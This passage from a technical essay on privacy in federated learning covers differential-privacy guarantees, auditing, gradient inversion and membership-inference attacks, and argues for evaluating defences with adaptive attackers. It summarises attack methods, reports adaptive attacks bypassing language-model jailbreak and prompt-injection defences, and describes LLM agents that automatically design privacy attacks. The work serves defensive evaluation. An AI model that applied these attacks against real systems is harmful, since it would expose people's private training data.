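This definition already covers the adaptive adversary. Any rule an attacker uses to tell $D$ from $D'$ amounts to a set $S$ of outputs on which the attacker answers "$D$". An attacker who knows $M$ can choose the best set for $M$, but the inequality holds for every set. The probabilities come entirely from the random draws, so only the draws have to stay secret. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) give their attacker the whole training algorithm with all its settings,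 remarking that privacy through obscurity is generally bad practice.

The definition covers an attacker who knows more than the adaptive adversary in the inference game. This attacker knows every record except one and has only two candidates for that one. If the defence is deterministic, the attacker can run $M$ on both candidate datasets and check which result matches the release. Pruning and sign compression are deterministic, so they can't satisfy the definition with any useful parameters unless the client adds randomness.

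The guarantee also survives any later computation, a property known as post-processing. Suppose someone applies a function $f$ to the released gradient. For any set $T$ of results, let $f^{-1}(T)$ be the set of released gradients that $f$ turns into a member of $T$. Then

$$\Pr[f(M(D))\in T] = \Pr[M(D)\in f^{-1}(T)] \;\le\; e^\varepsilon \Pr[f(M(D'))\in T] + \delta,$$

because $f^{-1}(T)$ is just another set $S$. The function could be a principal component analysis, a diffusion model or an attack that nobody has invented yet. It could also be the rest of the training, so the finished model has the same guarantee as the noisy gradients that produced it. The successful principal-component attack on DP-SGD doesn't contradict this, because at a nominal epsilon of about 97 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

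Each training step adds to epsilon, and the simplest rule is to sum the values for all steps. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), this gives an epsilon far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, while the finer accounting that Abadi and colleagues introduced can prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong answers when the dataset is $D$, and $\beta$ the share when it is $D'$. Differential privacy forces every attacker to satisfy

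$$\alpha + e^\varepsilon\beta \ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^\varepsilon\alpha + \beta \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta=0$, adding the two inequalities gives $(1+e^\varepsilon)(\alpha+\beta)\ge 2$. If both datasets are equally likely, the attacker's error rate is $(\alpha+\beta)/2$, so

$$\text{success rate} \;\le\; \frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}.$$

| Epsilon | Highest success rate | Highest advantage | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
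|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 99.97% |

Some mechanisms reach these limits. If a client answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 73.1% and lies otherwise, its epsilon is 1, and an attacker who assumes every answer is true will be right 73.1% of the time. Publishing the method does not weaken the guarantee, because the calculation already assumes the attacker knows it. But at an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone would permit an attack that almost never fails.

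Gaussian noise holds the attacker to a lower success rate than the table allows. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) equate a guarantee of $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess is then right about 55% of the time. By the same conversion, a single Gaussian release with an epsilon of 8 allows a success rate of about 80%, which is still a lot for an attacker to gain from one noisy gradient.

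### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition protects one record. For $k$ records that change together, one can apply the inequality $k$ times, moving through a chain of neighbouring datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$. With $\delta=0$ this gives

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in S].$$

In the inference game, 16 records usually share the secret. An epsilon of 0.5 per record therefore amounts to 8 for the whole batch, which raises the ceiling on the attacker's success to 99.97%. To keep the ceiling at 73%, the client would need an epsilon of 1/16 per record. Li and colleagues point out that this weaker protection for shared secrets is by design, because differential privacy aims to hide individuals while preserving a dataset's statistical properties. A client whose records all come from one person can treat the whole batch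 as a single record and clip its total gradient once. The guarantee then applies to the person, but the client needs more noise relative to the gradient.

Most proofs for DP-SGD also assume that the attacker doesn't know which records were in each batch. Random selection lowers epsilon because the attacker can't be sure that a given record was used. A federated server often chooses the participating clients itself, so secrecy about that choice doesn't protect them from the server.

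The software may also differ from the algorithm in the proof. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found such a difference in DP-SGD. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of clipped gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by the batch size, which depends on whether the record in question is in the batch. With 100 records, the noise in each entry ends up 1% larger than with 101. This difference cannot be detected from a single entry, but an informed adversary with 67,716 entries, as in the speech model, could estimate the noise level to within about 0.3%. Dividing by a number fixed in advance would be harmless post-processing.

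The leak grows with the number of entries. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attacker who misses half the true cases can have a false positive rate below 0.2, although the usual proof implies that the rate would be above 0.4. They also tested four published implementations, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and measured more leakage than the usual guarantee allows. These tests used small datasets, where one record changes the batch size by a larger proportion. However, they calculate that the rounded divisor in recent versions of Opacus can make the guarantee significantly weaker even when the dataset is large.

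### Auditing

An audit turns the hypothesis test around. The auditor runs the mechanism many times on two neighbouring datasets, attacks the outputs and counts the errors. Any attack with error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ proves that

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \max\!\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{\beta},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}\right).$$

If the attacker errs 5% of the time in each direction, epsilon is at least 2.9, and a developer who claimed an epsilon of 1 must have made a mistake. To allow for luck, auditors replace the observed error rates with upper confidence limits, so with 1,000 trials, even a flawless attack establishes only that epsilon is at least 5.60.

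A stronger attack makes an audit more informative, so auditors use the strongest adaptive adversary they can build. In their 2021 paper, Nasr and colleagues compared six attackers. The weakest could only query the finished model and guessed that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it was low. The strongest saw every training step, inserted its own gradients and chose the rest of the dataset so that the model already fitted it perfectly. It also set the learning rate to zero so that the noise never changed the model. The differential privacy guarantee covers this case even though no sensible developer would train this way.

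The 2023 paper used ordinary datasets. The auditor inserted an extra gradient, called a canary, whose only nonzero entry was as large as the clipping bound permits, then took the dot product of each released gradient with the canary. The dot products form two bell curves, one for batches with the canary and one for batches without it. Because the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, it can calculate how often rare errors occur from the frequency of common ones. In a simple test, this reduced the number of observations needed for a tight estimate from 100 million to 1,000.

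Newer auditing methods take less work. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) audits DP-SGD in a single training run with many canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes audits of language models after training.

| Audit | What the attacker could see or do | Proven epsilon | Measured epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Query the finished model (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.31 |
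| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | See every step, choose all data and insert gradients | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Plant one image, then test the finished model (CIFAR-10) | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | See every step and insert gradients (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 5.80 or 7.09, depending on the statistical method |
| *Let's Ask Gauss* | See the training steps, with many canaries in one run | several values | 63–84% of the proven value |
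| *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* | Test a finished language model, Pythia-1b | 5 | 0.086 |

The low figures could mean either that an attacker with limited access learns little or that the attack was weak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits from 2024 and 2025 came close to the proven value with access to the finished model alone, so some of the earlier gap was due to weak attacks. An honest-but-curious server can't insert gradients, but it sees every update it receives, so it is closer to the stronger attackers in the table than to someone who queries a finished model.

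Audits are also good at catching bugs. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested a program with a claimed epsilon of 1.27 that clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Their audit showed that epsilon was above 35. They also detected noise from a generator with only 100 possible starting values, and noise that was slightly too weak for the claimed epsilon, where the true value was 1.57. Because they examine single steps and calculate the total epsilon from theory, they would probably miss a mistake in how the program selects its batches.

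The same method can measure defences that have no privacy proof. When Nasr and colleagues clipped gradients to length 1 and added no noise, an attacker who saw only the finished model showed that epsilon was at least 26.8.

A defence can also be built to do well in audits. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying examples during training, and canaries are usually outliers. The filter scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model, so the proven epsilon doesn't change. The measured epsilon fell to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. It also fell when they used canaries designed to get past the filter. They acknowledge that either the filtered algorithm is more private than theory predicts or current audits miss some leakage. Until this is resolved, developers can rely only on the proven epsilon.

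### Auditing a single attribute

Li and colleagues study a narrower question, how well DP-SGD hides one attribute of one record. The auditor picks a record, and the challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to replace one attribute with a different value, then releases a noisy gradient. The auditor knows $M$ and all the other attributes, calculates the clipped gradient of the unchanged record and measures its distance from the released gradient. A large distance suggests that the attribute changed. To approximate the worst case, the auditor crafts an artificial record whose gradient responds as strongly as possible to the change.

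The census records have 14 attributes. The theoretical epsilon, which allows the entire record to change, was about 16 to 26 times the measured one (1.14 × 14 to 1.86 × 14). Li and colleagues think this justifies tolerating a large epsilon when the concern is attribute inference.

The protection may be weaker than this ratio suggests. The largest ratio comes from a clipping bound of 4 and $\sigma=0.1$, where the formula gives an epsilon of 194 and the measured value must have been about 7.4. Li and colleagues report 5,000 trials for a closely related test. If they used the same number here, even a perfect attack could establish an epsilon of only about 7.2 with 95% confidence, so the ratio may be large partly because there were too few trials to establish a higher value.

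The distance measure is also a weak test. Suppose changing an attribute moves a gradient with 10,000 entries by a distance of 1, and the noise in each entry has $\sigma=0.1$. The squared distance rises by 1 on average, but the noise alone gives it a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the attribute has two possible values, the auditor could calculate both candidate gradients and measure only along the line between them. The shift would then be ten standard deviations.

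### How much the worst case matters

An informed adversary with two candidates needs just one bit to succeed. Reconstructing an unknown photograph takes far more, so less noise might be enough to prevent it. Balle and colleagues made this argument precise. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the best blind guess comes close enough to the private record to count as a success. If the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, then for any attacker

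$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}] \;\le\; \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photographed car with a four-digit number plate. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of reading the plate is 0.5% at an epsilon of 4 and 30% at 8. At an epsilon of 10 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker.

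For whole images, the bound is useful even when epsilon is huge. Suppose the attacker knows only that the image's 3,072 pixel values form a vector of length at most 1, and succeeds by getting within a distance of 0.5. A blind guess succeeds with probability at most $0.5^{3072}$. An epsilon of 1,000 multiplies this limit by about $2^{1443}$, which still leaves practically no chance.

Real attackers know much more about photographs than that. The generators in earlier attacks described a picture with 128 numbers. If the same calculation applied to those numbers, the bound would become useless at an epsilon of about 89. Balle and colleagues also proved a converse, that a mechanism must satisfy differential privacy if it prevents exact reconstruction well enough for every pair of candidates and suitably weighted prior odds. A developer who wants protection regardless of what the attacker already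 knows therefore needs differential privacy.

In experiments, how well a given epsilon prevents reconstruction depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Balle and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct an image from a finished model's parameters. A large epsilon stopped this attack on handwritten digits with almost no loss of accuracy. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker all the noisy gradients from training, as a federated server would have. With this access, the reconstruction error at large epsilon fell by orders of magnitude. Even so, the attack began to work well only at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

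That attacker had no shortlist of candidate images. Hayes and colleagues gave another attacker ten candidates and every other training record. For each candidate, this attacker does the following:

1. It subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from each released gradient.
2. It computes the candidate's own clipped gradient at that step.
3. It multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products.
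4. It sums the results over all training steps.

The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest total. Hayes and colleagues also derived a new upper bound directly from the noise and sampling settings, and the attack nearly reached it.

They then held epsilon at 4 over 100 steps and changed the share of the data in each batch, adjusting the noise to match. With 1% of the data per batch, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time and the bound was about 20%. With 99%, the figures were 32% and 35%. A blind guess would be right 10% of the time. Reconstruction risk can therefore differ quite a lot at the same epsilon, and a developer who cares about reconstruction should calculate that risk separately. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a method for calculating a lower limit on the reconstruction error from the sampling rate and noise level of every training run on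 the data, along with separate samples that show how varied such data is. A developer can also run the calculation in reverse to choose the noise.

A bound on reconstruction doesn't protect an individual sensitive fact such as gender. A blind guess at gender is right at least half the time, so the bound on the attacker's chance of success, $\kappa e^\varepsilon$, exceeds 100% once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.7.

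In their 2021 paper, Nasr and colleagues also object to choosing a large epsilon because known attacks fail. They cite a model trained with an epsilon of 100,000, which provides no guarantee, and argue that attackers with every capability the proof allows can succeed about as often as its bound permits. They accept that attackers with realistic limits currently do much worse, but single out federated learning as a setting where participants see intermediate updates and can insert gradients. A relaxed threat model is therefore harder to justify there than for a company that trains in private and publishes only the trained model.

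### The cost in accuracy

The dispute matters because a small epsilon greatly reduces accuracy. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues still illustrated this with CIFAR-10 results from 2021 and 2022. The best accuracy was about 60% at an epsilon of 1, and getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8. Without differential privacy, the best models exceed 99%.

Training on public data first reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy. Hayes and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD.

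| Epsilon | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% |
| 10 | 89.09% |
| 100 | 91.27% |
| No differential privacy | 93.91% |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 increases accuracy by 27 percentage points, but it also raises the general ceiling on an attacker's chance of telling two neighbouring datasets apart, from 73% to over 99.99%. Going from 10 to 100 adds only about two more points of accuracy. This method helps only when suitable public data exists for the initial training, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that data.

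## The argument for testing against adaptive attackers, and the objections

Developers who can't accept the accuracy loss at a small epsilon use a defence without a proof, or DP-SGD with an epsilon too large to guarantee much. Their evidence of protection then comes from attacking the defence and seeing what happens. The case for making those attacks adaptive has four steps:

1. The attacker will know the defence or can work it out.
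2. A static attack's score depends on the attacker's ignorance.
3. A client can't take back a gradient, so attackers who learn about the defence later count too.
4. A claim of protection therefore has to hold against an attacker who has $M$.

### Who knows the defence

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Armies can change a key quickly, but too many people know a cipher's design for it to stay secret for long. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to machine learning in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limitations. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics cards could break it in 24 hours.

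In federated learning, the assumption that the attacker knows the defence is hardly pessimistic. Google and Apple write the keyboards whose updates they collect, so a curious employee could look up the defence in the company's code. Hospitals that train a model together have to agree on a defence and its settings. An outsider who intercepts updates knows less, but can often install the same app and study it. Li and colleagues therefore describe most of the heuristic defences they tested as a weak form of "security through obscurity".

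A developer might object that the defence's parameters, or the choice of defence, can stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this if the secret works like a cryptographic key. The secret needs many possible values, each client has to draw its own at random and replace it often, and the released gradients must not reveal it. Most of the secrets in the defences described so far don't meet these conditions.

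| Secret | Does it work as a key? |
|---|---|
| Pruning rate | No, the zeros reveal it |
| Noise level $\sigma$ | No, the attacker can often estimate it from the gradient's length |
| Which of 32 defences the clients share | No, it hides 5 bits at most |
| One client's random learning rate | No, it is a single number, which an attacker can fit along with the image |
| PRECODE's random vector | No, it is fresh each time but small enough for an attacker to fit |
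| Independent noise in every gradient entry | Yes |

The secret that does work is fresh noise in every entry, and the adaptive adversary never receives it. The definition already allows a defence to have a key.

### What a static score measures

A static attack can fail because the released gradient contains too little information or because the attacker misinterprets it. The score is the same in both cases, as the sign flip showed. In related fields, researchers have repeatedly found that static attacks failed for the second reason.

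Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks bypassed twelve defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

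The closest precedents concern membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on. MemGuard, a defence from 2019, distorts these scores just enough to mislead an attacker's classifier, but never changes the predicted label. The distortion therefore doesn't affect an attacker who uses only the labels.

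Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared a standard attack with an adaptive one on HAMP, a later defence that replaces the confidence scores with random ones in the same order. The standard attack, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The adaptive attack shows the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and records which ones it classifies correctly. A simple classifier, trained on models the attacker built for practice, then uses the 18 results to guess whether the image was in the training data. This attack identified almost three times as many training images.

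These precedents don't prove that every static test of a gradient defence is wrong. Knowing that a defence uses pruning or sign compression helps an attacker a lot, while knowing that it adds plain Gaussian noise often helps little. But a developer can't tell from a static score how much an attacker would gain by knowing the defence, so they have to run the adaptive attack to find out.

### A released gradient stays released

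A chatbot's operator can repair a broken filter to stop the next attack, but a client can't change a gradient it has already sent. An honest-but-curious server may store every update, so a client that pruned its gradients in 2019 on Zhu and colleagues' advice has no way to protect them against attacks published since. The protection has to last as long as the data is sensitive, which may be less than a year for a shopping list but is a lifetime for a genetic condition.

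Building an attack for a particular defence also takes less expert work than it used to. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples on their own. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the research defences. These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved greatly since.

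A year later, *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) used language-model agents to invent new attacks. One agent proposes ideas, another judges whether they are new, and a third improves the designs that have worked best so far. Other agents write the code, run it and analyse the result. All the agents can consult a shared record of earlier attempts. The search was limited to 100 designs per target, with five minutes to run each one.

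The agents had to tell which texts a language model had been trained on, using only the text it generated. When the target was a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the texts were arXiv papers, the best attack designed by people had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the agents' attack reached 0.73. The agents ran on an open-weight model, so an attacker wouldn't need access to a leading laboratory's system.

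AutoMIA tailors attacks to a model and a dataset. Tran and colleagues didn't test it against a defence or on gradients. But the user supplies the code that runs and scores each attack, so an attacker could presumably add a simulation of $M$ and let its agents search for an attack that works against it. As such tools improve, it becomes harder to justify assuming that an attacker will run an old attack unchanged.

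### Whether the attacks work in real training

Some researchers doubt that gradient inversion is much of a threat in practice, even without a defence. If they are right, building stronger attackers may seem pointless.

Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that Geiping and colleagues' attack used information a client has no need to share. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, and the attacker received these private values. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only averages over the whole training set, reconstructions of small images lost some detail, and that of a single high-resolution photograph became unrecognisable. The attacker also knew the images' labels. An attacker can use a gradient to infer which classes occur in a batch, but couldn't use the known methods to work out how many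 images belong to each. With ten classes, any batch of 16 images has repeats. Reconstructions got worse when the attacker also had to recover the labels.

Two years later, Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More than Enough is Too Much*, objected that production systems don't send gradients at all. A FedAvg client with $n$ examples, a batch size of $B$ and $E$ epochs of local training takes

$$\tau = \frac{E\,n}{B}$$

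steps before it replies. With 500 photographs, batches of 10 and five epochs, that is 250 steps, and the server sees only their combined effect.

They also found that the published code for several attacks set the network's initial weights to random values between −0.5 and 0.5. By default, the programming library PyTorch sets the initial weights of a layer with 400 inputs between −0.05 and 0.05. The wider range makes gradients larger and more revealing. With PyTorch's default weights, the reconstructions were very noisy, and with a trained network they were hardly recognisable. In a longer version from 2024, Wang, Hugh and Li added that attacks on ResNets depended on switching the client's model to evaluation mode. Clients don't train in this mode, which makes batch normalisation use stored averages instead of the private batch's own values.

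Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise found that several steps of local training make gradient matching much harder. They advise clients to use large batches, several local steps and complicated networks, and to check the models they receive for tampering. *Hear No Evil* adds that even the stealthiest attack by a malicious server depends on batch normalisation and a single local step.

These are good reasons to doubt the more alarming pictures in attack papers, but they apply mainly to images. Text is easier to recover because each token comes from a fixed list, so an attacker can test the candidates one by one. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that attacks on undefended language models reached ROUGE-1 scores of at least 0.87 out of 1, and calls gradient inversion a practical threat that takes few resources. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports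 that one such attack, DAGER, recovers text almost perfectly when the vocabulary is small, but that its brute-force search is very slow. *TIGER* (2026) warns that existing attacks on language models may fail for reasons such as sensitivity to small numerical errors, so their failures may understate the risk.

The advice to use large batches can also backfire, because inference attacks get stronger with batch size when all the records share the secret.

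The protection that local training steps provide also depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know. Wang, Hugh and Li think the most feasible attack is to imitate the client's whole training run on dummy data and match the combined update. The attacker would need to know the batch size, the learning rate, other optimiser settings and the number of examples. Whoever wrote the client's training code knows the settings, and a FedAvg server uses the number of examples to weight each client's update. The attacker still lacks the labels and the order of the batches, which makes the attack hard. A test of this protection should give the attacker everything the server has.

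The realism objection therefore bears on how large the risk is, but it doesn't favour static tests. Wang, Hugh and Li complain that earlier defence papers never showed that the attack worked before they added the defence. If an attack fails on undefended updates from realistic training, its failure on defended ones isn't evidence that the defence works. Underestimating attacks can also lead to weak defences. Wang, Hugh and Li made Outpost lightweight because they considered the attacks weak, and in Luo and colleagues' later comparison of five defences, Outpost leaked the most under gradient matching.

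### Attackers with generous data

Adaptive attacks often train a predictor, which requires data resembling the client's. Li and colleagues divided each dataset into private records for training the model, records for testing it, and public records for the attacker. The attacker's data therefore came from the same source as the private data. An attacking server whose only medical records came from another country would probably do worse.

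This objection is sound, but it also applies to a static attacker who trains a predictor. The remedy is to give both attackers the same data, which Learning to Invert didn't do in some of its comparisons.

The absolute scores still depend on the data, so a tester should vary its amount and source. An attacker with little data may also be able to use substitutes. Wu and colleagues' attack on a next-word model succeeded after training on random words. In face reconstruction, attackers commonly use an image generator trained on public photographs of people who don't appear in the private dataset.

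### When a failed attack counts

The hardest objection to answer is that attackers can always adapt further. A successful attack proves that a defence leaks, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker missed something. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) showed that even careful designers can miss a lot.

In model inversion, the attacker has a trained face classifier and tries to produce a recognisable picture of someone it learned to identify. The attacker searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that the classifier identifies as that person. NegLS, a defence from 2024, trains the classifier to be extremely overconfident, which leaves the search with almost no gradient to follow.

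The designers of NegLS tested modified attacks with either a higher learning rate or a different measure of error, called cross-entropy, but never with both. Smith and colleagues combined the two, raising the learning rate tenfold. They also tried the same learning rate with an error measure taken from NegLS. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the reconstructed face as the right person, for models trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

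| Attack | No defence | NegLS | Trap-MID | MIDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | 10.5% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| Cross-entropy, higher learning rate | 86.1% | 46.7% | 85.1% | 42.1% |
| Measure from NegLS, higher learning rate | 96.9% | 69.2% | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Part of the increase comes from the attack being stronger in general, since the undefended model leaked more too. But the undefended model's rate rose by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 6.6 for NegLS. Trap-MID, which plants false targets to mislead the search, leaked more under the stronger attack than the undefended model did under the standard one.

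MIDRE trains on images with random patches erased. Its designers had tested an attacker who accounts for the erasing and found that this didn't improve the attack. Changing the error measure and learning rate was simpler and did improve it. An attack can therefore be called adaptive and still miss a defense's weakness, as the max-pooling attack on DP-SGD did.

The same changes also did not work in every setting, so a tester has to tune each attack again for each defence. On a second dataset, they raised the leakage from NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%. When Smith and colleagues applied them to a different inversion attack, the changes helped against just three of 13 models, though NegLS was one of them (8.7% to 53.2%).

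Designers understandably test changes one at a time, since ten possible changes need only ten separate tests but can be combined in 1,024 ways. A reasonable compromise is to try a few hundred random combinations, which is about the number of settings Balunović and colleagues tried for each of their attacks. Automated agents could search further.

The scoring can also hide a leak. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For one model, it recognised 90.1% of the reconstructions, compared with 43.0% for the usual classifier.

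The choice of target matters at least as much. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the dataset and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, an attacker allowed 0.1% false positives could identify barely more than 0.1% of the members, so the defence looks excellent by the usual measure. Real models have a milder form of the same problem. An attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models identified about 4% of the training images overall, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

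Finding that image took 20,000 trained models. Aerni and colleagues got a close estimate from 64 models by planting 500 images with wrong labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. They chose the planted images to suit each defence. SELENA, for example, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model about each image using only the models that weren't trained on it. Its designers proved that this hides an image if the attacker queries only that image. But a near-duplicate elsewhere in the data can pass on a wrong label. When Aerni and colleagues planted mislabelled images that had duplicates, the attack's true positive rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

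Across the five defences Aerni and colleagues studied, this kind of targeting raised the measured leakage by a factor of 2 to more than 50. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private. They tried and failed to design a better attack for it, but the standard attack, aimed at mislabelled images, still identified 72.2% of them.

Failed attacks cannot prove that a defence is private, however many there are. This weakness applies to all empirical testing, but it is worse in static tests. A developer who needs certainty has to use a mathematical limit on the leak, such as a small epsilon. Other developers can use attacks to compare defences, if they test each with equal effort. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an epsilon above 100 million, which gives no meaningful guarantee. The other defences of similar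 accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. However, the attackers in this study saw only the finished model, and the gap might be smaller against a server that sees every gradient.

### A test procedure

The following procedure builds on the experiments and objections above.

1. State what the attacker knows. This includes the model, the local training settings, the type and parameters of $M$ and any shadow data. For everything that stays secret, explain why it works as a key.

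2. Attack the undefended updates first, under the training conditions the clients will really use. If this fails, try a stronger attack or an easier setting. Otherwise the defence has nothing to prevent and the test can't measure it.

3. Simulate $M$. The attacker applies it to shadow gradients or to the dummy's gradient, with fresh random draws, and takes advantage of any rounds in which the defence is off. For gradient matching, the tester can then compare how well the true input and the reconstruction fit the released gradient. If the true input fits better, the search failed, which is no evidence of protection. If a wrong reconstruction fits just as well, the defence may really have removed the information, at least as far as this attack can tell.

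4. Tune the attack for $M$. Change the distance measure, the learning rate and the way of shortening the gradient together as well as separately. Give the static attack and the attack on undefended updates the same number of trials, or the comparison will reward effort instead of knowledge.

5. Try several types of attack throughout training. Gradient matching, a trained inverter and an inference attack can rank the same defences differently. Some defences leak most in the first few rounds, while others leak when an attacker combines many rounds. Include the records most likely to stand out, and score reconstructions with more than one measure.

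6. Vary the auxiliary data separately from knowledge of $M$. Run both attackers with a little data, with a lot, and with data from a different population.

7. Report the static and adaptive scores together, along with the undefended score and the model's accuracy. DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy makes a useful comparison. In Feng and colleagues' test of 99% pruning, anyone who saw only the static score would have thought the defence worked.

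If the adaptive attacks fail, a paper should state in its claim which attacks it tried and how much they were tuned. *AEGIS*, for instance, limits its claim of a 99% reduction to "the attacks we consider".
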